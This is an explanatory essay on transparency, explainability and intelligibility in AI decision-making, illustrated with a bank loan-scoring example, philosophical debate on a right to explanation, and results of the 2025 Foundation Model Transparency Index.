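# Explainability, transparency and intelligibility as principles for AI decisions

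## What transparency, explainability and intelligibility each ask for

Governments, standards bodies and companies apply the principles of transparency, explainability and intelligibility to artificial intelligence (AI), above all to systems that help decide things about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. Transparency means that outsiders can get information about a system. Explainability means that someone can give reasons for its output, and intelligibility means that a particular person understands it. Published lists of AI principles often merge these principles or use one word for all of them, usually "transparency". *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020) cites a count of 84 sets of ethical guidelines in which transparency was the most common principle.

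An ordinary loan shows how much the three can differ. Suppose a bank buys a scoring model from a software company. The model uses an application to estimate how likely the applicant is to default, or fail to repay. A self-employed courier asks for 15,000 euros to replace her van. The model estimates her risk at 31%, and the bank's limit is 20%, so the loan officer turns her down.

The software company is the developer, the organisation that builds the system (EU law calls it the provider). The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The courier is the affected person. An overseer is anyone whose job includes checking the system, and this loan has at least three. The loan officer works inside the bank, as does a model validator who tests models before and during use. The banking supervisor, a public authority, checks the system from outside the bank.

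All of these people may ask about the same 31%, but they want different answers. The developer's engineers want to know whether it came from a fault, such as an empty field that the software read as zero income. The loan officer has ten minutes for each file and needs to know whether the model tends to get cases like this wrong. The validator wants to know whether the model predicts as well for this bank's customers as it did on the developer's test data. The supervisor is less concerned with the courier than with the bank, and asks who approved the model, what tests they ran and who can switch it off. The courier wants to know why the bank refused her, whether it had her facts right, and what she can do about it.

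In an article, the French telecoms company Orange divides the audience for explanations in much the same way: technical staff who debug a model, auditors and inspectors, professionals such as banking advisers, and members of the public such as bank customers. It adds that AI experts developed the existing explanation techniques for other AI experts, so the results often suit the technical staff but few people in the other groups.

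### A test for each principle

Each principle becomes easier to handle as a question with a yes or no answer.

Transparency requires that information about the system and its use be available to someone outside the team that built it. That could include the fact that the bank uses a model, the data behind it, its error rate or its known weaknesses. The validator can check this without statistics, by seeing whether she can get the relevant document. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft templates for public documentation of this kind.

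Explainability requires that someone can produce reasons for an output, either from the system itself or by applying a method to it. For the courier's 31%, one such reason is "high card balance, short time in business." A reason can be mistaken about what drove the score, so being able to produce one doesn't establish why the system gave that output.

Intelligibility means that a particular person understands the system well enough for a particular task, so a claim that a model is intelligible is incomplete unless it specifies both. In 2018, a House of Lords committee called for AI systems "intelligible to developers, users and regulators", as the UK parliamentary briefing *Interpretable machine learning* (2020) records. That phrase specifies the people but not the tasks. The term is less common than "transparency" and "explainability", though Microsoft also uses it in its internal standard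 for AI.

### Why a trained model is hard to read

In older software, a programmer wrote the rule, such as "refuse if debts exceed 40% of income", and anyone who could find that line of code could read it. The developer of a trained model instead collects records of, say, 200,000 past loans, each with twenty facts about the borrower and whether the borrower repaid. The developer also picks a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training program then changes those numbers a little at a time so that the formula's estimates move closer to the recorded outcomes. The trained model is the formula with the final values of those numbers.

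Some such formulas are quite readable. Credit scorers have long used logistic regression, which multiplies each fact *x* by a weight *b*, adds everything up, and squeezes the total into a probability:

*z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₂₀x₂₀*, and then *p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)*

A credit-risk model that weights twenty facts about an applicant has 21 numbers, one weight for each fact plus a constant. If the weight on card balance is positive, a higher balance raises the estimated risk, whatever else is in the application. A validator can go through the whole model in an afternoon.

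Suppose the same twenty facts go into a small neural network with two intermediate layers of 100 units each. Every unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the result. This network has 12,301 parameters: 2,100 feeding the first layer, 10,100 between the layers and 101 leading to the output. No single parameter represents anything a banker would recognise, and the effect of the card balance now depends on the other nineteen facts. The developer can print out every number but has no short, true description of what the numbers do together. This network is also tiny compared with large language models, which have billions of parameters.

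People call such a model a black box. Orange attributes the opacity to the complexity of the calculations and the large number of parameters. Reading the program code doesn't solve the problem. Larsson and Heintz point out that unfair results tend to arise from how the algorithm and the data interact during training, which a reviewer is unlikely to find in the code. The Council of Europe accepts, in the explanatory report to its 2024 convention on AI, that even those who design or deploy the system often can't trace exactly how it reached an outcome.

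From here on, interpretability means how well a human can follow a model's inner workings. The regression is much more interpretable than the network.

### Each without the others

Suppose the developer publishes the whole network, all 12,301 numbers and the code that runs them. It could hardly be more open, and the loan officer who downloads the file learns nothing about the courier. The commentary on the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, part of a set of AI principles from an organisation of mostly rich countries, allows for this. Transparency there does not generally extend to source code or proprietary datasets, partly because they may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome. (Trade secrets are the other reason.)

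The reverse case, a model that is explainable but not transparent, is common in commerce. The developer's engineers can break any score down into its causes, but under the contract the bank receives only the score. Nobody at the bank can see the reasons, so the courier is told only the score.

A third case is harder to spot because everything seems to work. The developer supplies a feature attribution, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs. The average applicant's risk is 12% and the courier's is 31%. The method assigns 12 of the 19 extra points to her card balance, 4 to her short time in business and 3 to the size of the loan. The officer reads this as advice and tells her that clearing the card will cut her risk by 12 points to 19%, just under the limit. She clears it and applies again, but the model returns 24%. The points described how her facts, in combination, moved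 her score away from the average, which didn't predict what the model would return if one fact changed. So the bank had the information and a correct explanation, but the officer still didn't understand the model well enough to advise a customer.

A person can also come to understand a model without any explanation. Suppose a different officer has used the score for three years and tracked the loans she approved despite a poor score. She has found that seasonal businesses repay far more often than the model predicts. She has no documents from the developer and has never seen a reason for a single score, yet she knows when to overrule it. Explaining a score to an applicant is a separate task, and she could not do it. Some legislators accept this kind of oversight. According to the law firm Wiggin, a committee of British MPs argued in 2024 that some models will remain unexplainable and that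 the effort should go into examining their outputs. But the officer's knowledge goes out of date when the developer releases a new version, and she may not hear of the change unless the developer discloses it.

### How the main documents use the words

Anyone who takes these distinctions to the policy documents will find the same words attached to different things.

In an influential philosophy paper, *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) compared six well-known sets of AI principles, containing 47 principles in all, and found that they fitted under five headings. Four come from medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. The fifth, which they called explicability, was new. It combines intelligibility, which answers "how does it work?", with accountability, which answers "who is responsible for the way it works?". Intelligibility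 here means intelligibility to experts such as engineers as well as non-experts such as patients and business customers.

The six documents used a range of words for this. Two had "transparency", one had "transparency" and "accountability", the Lords committee had "intelligibility", and the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil society groups, wrote of systems being "understandable and interpretable". Floridi and Cowls treat these as different terms for one principle. That is a fair summary of the drafters' concerns, but it hides large differences in what the terms require people to do. The developer that published its 12,301 numbers could claim to have met the demand for transparency, but it would still be far from meeting the Lords committee's demand for intelligibility.

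In the OECD text, transparency starts with telling people that AI is in use and extends to helping them understand how developers build and train a system and how it operates. Explainability means enabling people affected by an outcome to understand how it came about, well enough to challenge it. Because it requires understanding, it is closer to intelligibility than to merely giving reasons. It covers the courier, who is affected by the outcome, but the loan officer, who has to decide whether to trust the score, is covered only by the more general provisions on transparency.

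The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which included Floridi, divided transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. Its *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) gives organisations questions to ask themselves about each. The traceability questions include whether they can trace which data and which model or rules led to a decision. The explainability questions are whether they explained the decisions to users and whether they continuously survey users on whether they understand them. The communication questions include whether they told users about error rates and gave them training material. Under the group's earlier guidelines, which PANELFIT's *Ethical and legal issues* restates for researchers, an explanation should also be timely and suit the recipient's expertise.

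That survey question is unusual because it treats understanding as something to investigate. But the glossary defines a user as someone who uses, supports or maintains the product, and has a separate word, "subject", for people like the courier. So the survey covers the bank's staff but not her, even though the introduction to the same questions refers to decisions that affected people should understand. The glossary also defines explainability as being intelligible to non-experts, and interpretability as "comprehensibility, explainability, or understandability", which leaves the reader with three words for one idea. The transparency section lists "explicability" among its glossary terms, but the glossary has no entry for it.

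NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk management framework that the institute is now revising, separates these ideas most clearly. Transparency can show what happened in a system, explainability can show how the system reached a decision, and interpretability can show why it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user. NIST also warns that a developer may see these characteristics differently from a deployer.

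The Council of Europe's explanatory report reverses NIST's meanings of explainability and interpretability. It defines explainability as the capacity to give understandable explanations of *why* a system produced an output, and interpretability as the ability to understand *how* it makes its predictions. This difference could cause real trouble if a bank's contract calls for an "explainable" model. A developer that follows NIST might deliver an account of the mechanism, including the layers, the inputs and how the score is produced, while the bank's lawyer, who has read the Council of Europe's report, expects reasons for each refusal.

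Other definitions divide the terms differently. According to Orange, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin uses "explainability" only for attempts to explain a black box after the fact, and "interpretability" for models that need no such help, while the engineering body IEEE defines explainability as how readily a stakeholder can understand the information made available. The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability* puts nearly everything under transparency, including whether using the system is justified at all. Hooper and Lunn (2024), in *A Scoping Review of Transparency and Explainability in AI Ethics Guidelines*, also treat transparency as the umbrella term, and cite earlier research that found the two concepts hard to tell apart in guidelines. One reason may be that guidelines leave little room for definitions. In nine of the ten documents Hooper and Lunn sampled, one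 from each of ten leading AI countries, the passages on both subjects together ran to fewer than 200 words. The sample is small, and they chose each document by taking the first suitable search result.

The word "transparency" may itself encourage people to confuse seeing a system with understanding it. Larsson and Heintz trace the word to a common metaphor in which knowing is seeing, so something one can see through sounds like something one understands. But people can see the published network without understanding it. Larsson and Heintz instead emphasize the question of whom a system should be transparent for.

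The table shows where each source puts the three ideas. The bottom row is the usage from here on.

| Source | Information is available | Reasons can be produced | A person understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Cowls | no separate word | intelligibility | intelligibility |
| OECD | transparency | explainability | explainability, for affected people |
| *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* | traceability, communication | explainability | explainability |
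| NIST | transparency | explainability (how), interpretability (why) | interpretability |
| Council of Europe | transparency | explainability (why) | interpretability (how) |
| Usage here | transparency | explainability | intelligibility |

### Principles and requirements

A principle states an aim, while a requirement is a duty with a stated test or a consequence for failing it. Documents don't always use the words this way. The EU expert group calls transparency "Requirement #4" of its seven, but the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* is a self-assessment with no pass mark, and a bank that answers "no" to the survey question incurs no obligation. Under the OECD principle, organisations "should commit" to transparency and give plain information about a decision "where feasible and useful". *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies,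 lists the American framework as voluntary and non-binding. The Council of Europe's convention creates obligations for states, but its drafters kept the principles general so that each state could fit them to its own law. The EU's AI Act goes further and places duties directly on developers.

Each of these aims can be written as a requirement in about a sentence, which shows what meeting the aim would involve. Transparency could require the developer to give the bank a list of the training data and the error rates before the sale. Explainability could require the bank to send the main reasons with every refusal. Intelligibility could require each officer, before using the score, to review forty past applications with it and catch at least eight of the ten that the model got badly wrong. If the developer held back the product until officers could do that, the test would also be a release criterion,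 a result that a system must reach before its release.

A developer can write documentation on its own, but to learn whether loan officers understand the model, it needs access to loan officers, who work for its customer. According to a footnote in the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)*, where developers have no direct contact with users, the organisation has to make sure that users understand the system and has to report any misunderstandings to the development team.

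## Arguments for and against a duty to make AI decisions understandable

A test in which loan officers review forty old applications requires time and money from the bank and the developer, so they need a reason to run it. Philosophers have given three main reasons for making AI decisions understandable: people can then contest decisions and plan around them, someone can answer for a decision, and overseers can catch errors. Each reason concerns different people, and an objection that defeats one may not affect the others.

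### Contesting decisions and planning a life

The courier's best case comes from Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*. Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. Such a limit has to protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives, and come at a tolerable cost. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy": putting their interests to decision-makers, adapting their behaviour to the rules, and getting mistakes corrected.
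2. Opaque rules and algorithms threaten this interest in institutions that people can't avoid and that hold authority over them.
3. Explanations protect the interest better than other kinds of information do.
4. Decision-makers can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. So people have a right to explanations from these institutions.

She uses the case of Kyle Behm for the third step. Employers turned him down for several low-skill jobs after he took personality tests. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family, and with only a score they wouldn't know why the employer thought the test relevant, so they couldn't say what was wrong with using it.

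Under Vredenburgh's right, the bank would owe the courier only the rule it applied, the main reasons for that rule, and general facts about what helps borrowers repay. It would not have to reconstruct how the model produced 31%. Her example is an Australian welfare algorithm that spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, and so sent false debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, recipients could correct mistakes without knowing how the government had processed their own files.

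She settles on this content because of a dilemma. Most applicants can't use a full account of a complex model, a simple account may be too crude to help them, and an account tailored to each person costs too much. She proposes a high-level description of the rules plus free help from experts and advocates, like the caseworkers who guide people through the welfare system. When a high-stakes decision allocates harms or entitlements, she would rule out an opaque procedure that gives people no chance to learn how to meet its rules.

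That still leaves the courier with a problem. She cleared her card on the officer's advice and the model refused her again. A general fact such as "borrowers with lower balances repay more often" would have misled her just as badly. Vredenburgh's explanations are good for challenging a rule and for planning over several years, but they are a poor guide to what one model will do next month. (She does allow for more personal explanations in societies where credit matters more.)

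Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that people have no right to most kinds of explanation for most decisions. Cordasco and Véliz (2026) accept that people have an interest in self-advocacy but deny that this interest alone can support a general right to explanation. They argue that an explanation is useful only if it is true and can be independently checked, and that requiring such explanations makes decisions worse when decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go. Their objection seems stronger for choosing a chief executive than for deciding on a loan, because a bank can say in advance what it is trying to predict. Cordasco and Véliz still think that legality, fairness and trust can justify a demand for explanation.

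Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that understanding why a decision is correct serves fairness, trust, contestability and planning better than seeing the algorithm's inner workings. This is close to what Vredenburgh wants for the courier, but it would not satisfy the validator. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, in *Justifiability and AI*, distinguish the reason that moved someone to act from a reason that would justify the act, and argue that explanations produced after the fact supply at most the second kind. A refusal can be justified even if the model reached it through a coding fault, and the validator is looking for such faults.

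### Someone to answer for the decision

Floridi's principle of explicability joins intelligibility to accountability, and the link between the two can be put as an argument:

1. When a decision wrongs someone, a person ought to answer for it.
2. A person can answer for a decision only if she was in a position to judge it and reject it.
3. To judge a model's output, she has to know what considerations lay behind it.
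4. So the person who uses the output has to know them.

Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, imagines a doctor whose diagnostic model reports skin cancer without giving a reason. The model may well be more accurate than the doctor. But a doctor who doesn't know when to rely on it has lost control of the decision, and Cheon asks how that doctor could be responsible to the patient.

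One reply is that responsibility doesn't require understanding. A legislature could make the bank pay for every wrongful refusal, whatever its staff knew about the model, much as the law can make a dog's owner pay for a bite. The courier would get her compensation, and the bank would have a motive to buy a better model, but still nobody could tell her what went wrong. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) notes that philosophers disagree about whether opaque AI ever leaves nobody responsible, but that it clearly makes it harder to give reasons afterwards. The argument therefore works only if responsibility means giving an account of the decision, rather than paying for the harm.

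### Whether the duty belongs to the tool or the decision

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, agrees that the point of explicability is human control, by which he means the ability to accept, disregard, challenge or overrule an output. But he thinks a principle of explicable AI wrongly attaches the duty to the AI, because the need for an explanation depends on what an act does to other people, whoever or whatever performs it. He wants an explanation when his daughter hits her brother but not when she suddenly starts to dance, and it would be odd to conclude from this that children must be explicable.

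Robbins also argues that a blanket principle would rule out useful tools. One program listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and was about thirty seconds faster. Robbins thinks it can't do harm because a missed case leaves the caller no worse off than before, though in a footnote he acknowledges the concern that operators might stop listening for the signs themselves.

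Refusing a loan does call for an explanation, so on his view a bank shouldn't leave refusals to an opaque model. He doesn't think an explainable model would help either, because of what he calls a catch-22. A human can check the model's reasons only by knowing which considerations are acceptable. But a bank that already knows this can write those considerations into ordinary software and doesn't need machine learning.

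The catch is weaker than it seems, because a bank may know that card balance and time in business are acceptable grounds, and that race is not, without knowing how much each should count. Credit scorers who use logistic regression choose the facts and let the model learn the weights from data. A validator can check the grounds even though she could not have written the formula. Robbins mainly has deep learning in mind, and his argument is stronger there, because a network can combine acceptable facts in ways that nobody has approved. For example, high debt may be a fair ground for refusing a loan even when the combination of high debt and a particular postcode is not.

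Buijsman agrees that the decision is what needs explaining, but draws the milder conclusion that a bank or hospital can use an opaque model as long as people can explain the final decision without it. He describes a system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that suggests possible diagnoses and further tests. Clinicians make the final decision and can explain it from the test results. At a health insurer, a model pays out high-scoring claims automatically and passes the rest to an employee, who assesses them without AI help. If the courier's bank copied the insurer, the officer would decide on the loan for her own reasons, without ever seeing the 31%. But this approach suits claims better than loans, because nobody contests an insurance payment, whereas a borrower who gets a loan she can't repay may have a real grievance about the approval.

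### Catching errors, and whether accuracy is enough

The argument from error concerns overseers most directly:

1. Even an accurate model gets some cases wrong.
2. Deployers count on people to catch those cases.
3. People catch more of them if they understand when and why the model fails.
4. So those people should understand the model.

The main objection to such a duty is that AI decisions need only be accurate, not understandable. Buijsman sets out several versions of this objection, which he rejects. The philosopher Alex London argues that medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments work, so it is unreasonable to demand one from AI. (Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain.) London says that when little is known about causes, preferring an explainable model to a more accurate one leads to missed diagnoses and needless tests. Durán and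 Jongsma argue that a reliable system must fit what experts know as well as perform well on tests, so a program that predicted criminality from faces would not count as reliable, however well it scored.

Cheon accepts that nobody needs to explain how a pill works if it has proved safe and effective and people know when to take it. But patients trust the pill because they trust the people and institutions that tested it. People also expect a decision about a loan or a job to be fair, and Cheon argues that nobody can check its fairness if the grounds for it are hidden. The comparison with medicine also implies a demanding standard of evidence for developers. A drug trial measures what happens to patients, so the equivalent for a model that scores loan applicants would be a trial of the bank's actual decisions, with officers using the score. A high accuracy figure on the developer's test data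 is much weaker evidence.

This is also Buijsman's main reply: the accuracy of a model is not the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. A calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose the model makes *E* errors and the officer overrules it *n* times, and in a fraction *q* of those cases the model really was wrong. If every decision is a plain yes or no, the number of errors becomes

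*E + n(1 − 2q)*

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 applications wrong and an officer overrules it 60 times. If she picks those cases at random, about 6 of them will be real errors. She corrects those 6 but reverses 54 correct decisions, so the total number of errors rises to about 148. If she understands the model well enough that 40 of the 60 are real errors, the total falls to 80. Overruling reduces the number of errors only when *q*, the share of overruled decisions that were wrong, is above one half. This count treats all errors as equally serious.

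A defender of accuracy could answer that the bank should then forbid officers to overrule the model, which would keep the total at 100. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results after all the problems of human use, we can't argue against it on the basis of outcomes. He doubts that this happens often when people must either follow an output or actively disagree with it, and he cites experiments in which accurate tools failed to improve people's decisions. He admits that the usual explanations have seldom helped either, which he attributes to their failure to help people understand the model.

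A bank or hospital may not have to choose between accuracy and explainability. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between the two. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* argues that preferring highly accurate black boxes to less accurate but more interpretable systems may itself be a "lethal prejudice", since it may reduce the benefits of AI to patients or even harm them.

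Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, disputes the importance of the black-box problem. She argues that people want interpretability as a means to other aims, which they can pursue directly. Buijsman discusses three of these aims. The first is to justify relying on the model, for which a good track record is enough. The second is to prevent discrimination, which a bank can detect by comparing refusal rates between groups. The third is to settle disagreements between a person and the model, for which Krishnan thinks it is enough to know which facts the model considered.

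Krishnan's case is strongest on discrimination. Vredenburgh points out that US discrimination law relies on statistical patterns, because unfairness is hard to detect in a single case. But once a troubling pattern turns up, the law requires the employer to justify the practice, and that takes an explanation. Krishnan is less convincing on disagreements. If the officer thinks the courier is a good risk but the model predicts otherwise, a list of the facts the model used won't show which of them is right. The courier may also accept every fact in her file but dispute what the bank inferred from them, and Buijsman sees no good substitute for an explanation in that case.

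### The double standard

Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics hold AI to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces their reasoning to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker, and if so, critics are wrong to complain that it should be more transparent.

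There are good reasons to accept the first premise. A loan officer who says she refused the courier because of her card balance may be wrong about her own motives. A validator can also run the model a thousand times with one fact changed, but no officer would agree to so many tests. The second premise is harder to accept. A fault in the model affects every applicant at every bank that bought it, while an officer's blind spot affects only her own files. That seems a good reason to hold the model to a higher standard. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a double standard for two kinds of situation.

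In lending, the duty to explain decisions would remain even if AI and people were held to the same standard. US credit law, as Vredenburgh notes, requires lenders to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision, so a bank that used no AI would still have to give a rejected applicant its reasons. She adds that the standard for algorithms should be at least as strict as for people, since techniques for explaining algorithms make reasons easier to produce. The objection that AI is held to a double standard does undermine the demand for a complete account of a model's inner workings, since loan officers aren't expected to explain their own thinking that fully.

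### A fifth principle or a means to the other four

Floridi and his co-authors placed explicability beside the four principles of bioethics, but they also gave it the role of supporting those four. Robbins quotes their claim that AI will promote human autonomy only if people have "knowledge of how AI would act instead of us" when they choose who should decide. Similarly, it is hard to tell whether a model is fair or does more good than harm without knowing something about how it behaves. Critics reply that if explicability serves the original four principles, those principles already require whatever explanation is necessary to meet them, so a fifth adds nothing.

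Cheon treats explicability as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless something weightier overrides it, as bioethicists usually treat the other four principles. It applies only where a decision matters morally. Accuracy may override it in a diagnosis, speed in an emergency, and privacy when a full explanation would expose sensitive facts about an applicant. Yet Cheon also calls explicability instrumental, a way of securing autonomy and trustworthiness, so the two sides are closer than they seem and differ mostly on who has to make the case. If explicability is merely a means, the courier has to show that an explanation would serve her better than, say, an independent audit, whereas if it is a duty, the bank has to justify withholding one.

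### What deployers and overseers can claim

Robbins argues that the explanation should go to the person using the algorithm, because a loan applicant can't judge whether her debt-to-income ratio was a fair ground for refusal. Cheon replies that both should receive one. Decision-makers need an explanation to stay in control, and the people they decide about need one so that their trust has some basis, even if it isn't always enough for them to judge the decision.

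The argument from self-advocacy supports giving explanations to affected people, but little more. In this argument, the officer only passes on the bank's rule, which she can do without knowing when the model fails. The free advisers would need to understand the institution well, but their job is to help the courier deal with it, not to overrule the score.

The argument from responsibility supports making AI decisions intelligible to the deployer. It applies to the officer who signs the refusal and to the managers who chose the model, since they too may have to account for its use.

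Only the argument from error gives overseers their own claim to understand AI decisions. It also suggests that they need to understand enough to be right more often than wrong when they step in. Grote reaches a similar conclusion about medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*, arguing that opacity is a problem insofar as it may stop a model from working reliably beyond its original data or stop clinicians from deciding well with it. In a bank, the first problem concerns the validator and the second concerns the loan officer. The bank could remove the officer's need to understand the model by hiding the score from her or forbidding her to overrule it. The validator would still need to understand it, because someone has to notice when the model no longer suits the bank's customers.

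## How developers disclose information about their systems

When a bank uses a loan-scoring model built by another company, the bank's validator learns most of what she knows about the model from that company. The company might tell her that the training data covered loans from 2015 to 2022 and that few of those borrowers were self-employed. It might also give an error rate for each type of borrower and forbid using the score for mortgages. Developers of large language models may also disclose how much computing power they used, which gives a rough idea of the model's scale and environmental impact.

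### Documents and their readers

*Transparency in Generative AI Systems* (Smith and Luka, 2026), a Google-funded guide for managers, sorts the usual disclosure documents by what they describe. A datasheet covers a dataset. A model card covers a trained model, including its intended uses, test results and known failures. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document that would break down test results by group, so readers could see, for example, whether a model makes more mistakes about older people. A system card covers the whole application around a model, including its interface and safeguards.

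In the loan example, the developer would write the model card. The bank would write the system card, because only the bank knows about its 20% limit, the screen where officers see the score, and the rules for overruling it. However, companies that run chatbots on their own models often publish one document that serves as both.

Developers may give customers instructions for use, which EU law requires for some systems, or a guide such as Microsoft's Transparency Notes. A public register helps people who don't yet know that a system exists. In 2020, for example, Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers of the algorithms their city governments use.

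Developers disclose more to some audiences than to others. IBM keeps the training data for its Granite language models from the public but gave an auditing firm access to it. A bank that signs a confidentiality agreement may get test results that the developer would never publish. Public documents therefore contain the minimum that a customer can learn, and a developer that publishes little may tell a large client more.

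### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most detailed measurement of public disclosure covers foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The index does not cover a small loan-scoring model, for example, but its results show how much developers disclose when researchers ask them directly.

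Each indicator covers one piece of information and is scored zero or one. Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, labour, computing power and money. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and how the company released it. The other 36 concern its use, including the rules for customers and the number of users.

The researchers contacted 23 companies and asked each to report on its flagship model. Seven did, and the researchers wrote reports on six others from public documents. Two researchers scored each indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. The team then sent the companies their scores and invited corrections, after which the average score rose by nearly ten points.

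| Company | Score | Main customers | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | businesses | company |
| Writer | 72 | businesses | company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | businesses | company |
| Anthropic | 46 | both | researchers |
| Google | 41 | both | company |
| Amazon | 39 | businesses | company |
| OpenAI | 35 | both | company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | both | researchers |
| Meta | 31 | consumers | company |
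| Alibaba | 26 | both | researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | both | researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | consumers | researchers |
| xAI | 14 | both | researchers |

The average is 40.69. (One passage of the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the scores in the table produce that average.)

Companies disclosed least about their training data. They earned 15% of the available points for disclosing its basic properties, such as size and mix of languages, compared with 69% for their rules on acceptable use. Midjourney and Mistral earned no points for disclosing what went into their models. Google argued that exact figures for computing power could reveal trade secrets to competitors and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. Anthropic cited competitive advantage and intellectual property as reasons for withholding information on 27 indicators. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits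 discourage companies from discussing their data.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't make up for this. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all published weights and still scored 32 or less. In August 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

### How far transparency fell

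The average transparency score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. Much of the fall in 2025 comes from changes in how transparency was measured.

For the 2025 edition, the researchers wrote 55 new indicators, adapted 36 and kept 9 unchanged. They also made some indicators stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for.

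Four of the 13 companies were also new to the index, and they averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies in both years fell about 6 points, from about 55 to about 49, compared with 17 points for the overall average. Even that comparison is between scores on different sets of questions. The researchers also had to write the 2025 reports for Anthropic and Mistral, which had written their own the year before.

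Some companies have stopped disclosing facts they used to disclose, which is better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Companies have also become less willing to take part in the index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, but only 30% did in 2025. Several large developers clearly became more secretive, while IBM and Writer became much more open.

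As of early December 2026, the researchers had not published a newer edition. The scores therefore describe the flagship models of mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced.

Critics have also questioned what the index measures. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, objected that an early edition rewarded projects for documenting very specific things in a particular format. The scorers marked the open model BLOOM-Z as not reporting who owned its computers, although its developers had stated this in their paper. Since 2024, companies have been able to answer the questions themselves, which should prevent such mistakes but also rewards companies that put more effort into answering.

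### Why suppliers to businesses score higher

The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, the seven that serve both markets averaged 30, and the two that serve mainly consumers averaged 22.5. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more because they take on the model's risks when they build it into their own products. A bank that could be sued over a refused loan, for example, has more reason to ask about training data than someone chatting with a bot. According to IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI*, IBM publishes documentation for its Granite 4.0 models in a machine-readable format so that businesses can compare models and check them against their own policies.

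Another possible explanation is that all four business suppliers wrote their own reports, and companies that did so scored about twice as high as the others. But among the seven companies that wrote their own reports, the business suppliers averaged 68 and the other three 36, so reporting effort doesn't account for the whole gap. The sample is tiny, though, and Amazon, with 39, scored much closer to Google than to IBM. One company also declined to take part because it considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for a business that sells to enterprises.

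A bank that chose its supplier by these scores might also get a weaker model. IBM said its Granite 3 8B model cost about 10 million dollars, a small sum in this industry. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about computing power for the models thought to have used the most.

### What the validator could learn from IBM

Suppose the bank's supplier adds IBM's Granite language model to the next version of its product, to summarise the bank statements that applicants send in. The validator looks up IBM's answers in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*. They contain far more information about how IBM made the model than a system card usually does.

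IBM discloses that it trained Granite on 12 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and names the outside companies that licensed data to it. About 40% of the documents dealt with finance and business, which is encouraging for a bank. About 80% were in English and only 0.59% in Dutch, so a bank whose customers write in Dutch would know to test the model's Dutch first.

She doesn't learn whether Granite misreads the irregular income of a self-employed courier. IBM could hardly tell her, since it has never seen this bank's applicants and, as Wan and colleagues report, lacks important information about how customers use its models. IBM publishes a score of 0.85 for "discrimination", where higher is better, but that score comes from a test of how the model responds to harmful questions and doesn't show whether its summaries are less accurate for some applicants than for others.

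She also has to check which version the supplier is using, since it may be neither Granite 3.3 nor Granite 3.0. The index lists 3.3 as IBM's flagship, but many of IBM's figures, including the discrimination score, are for 3.0.

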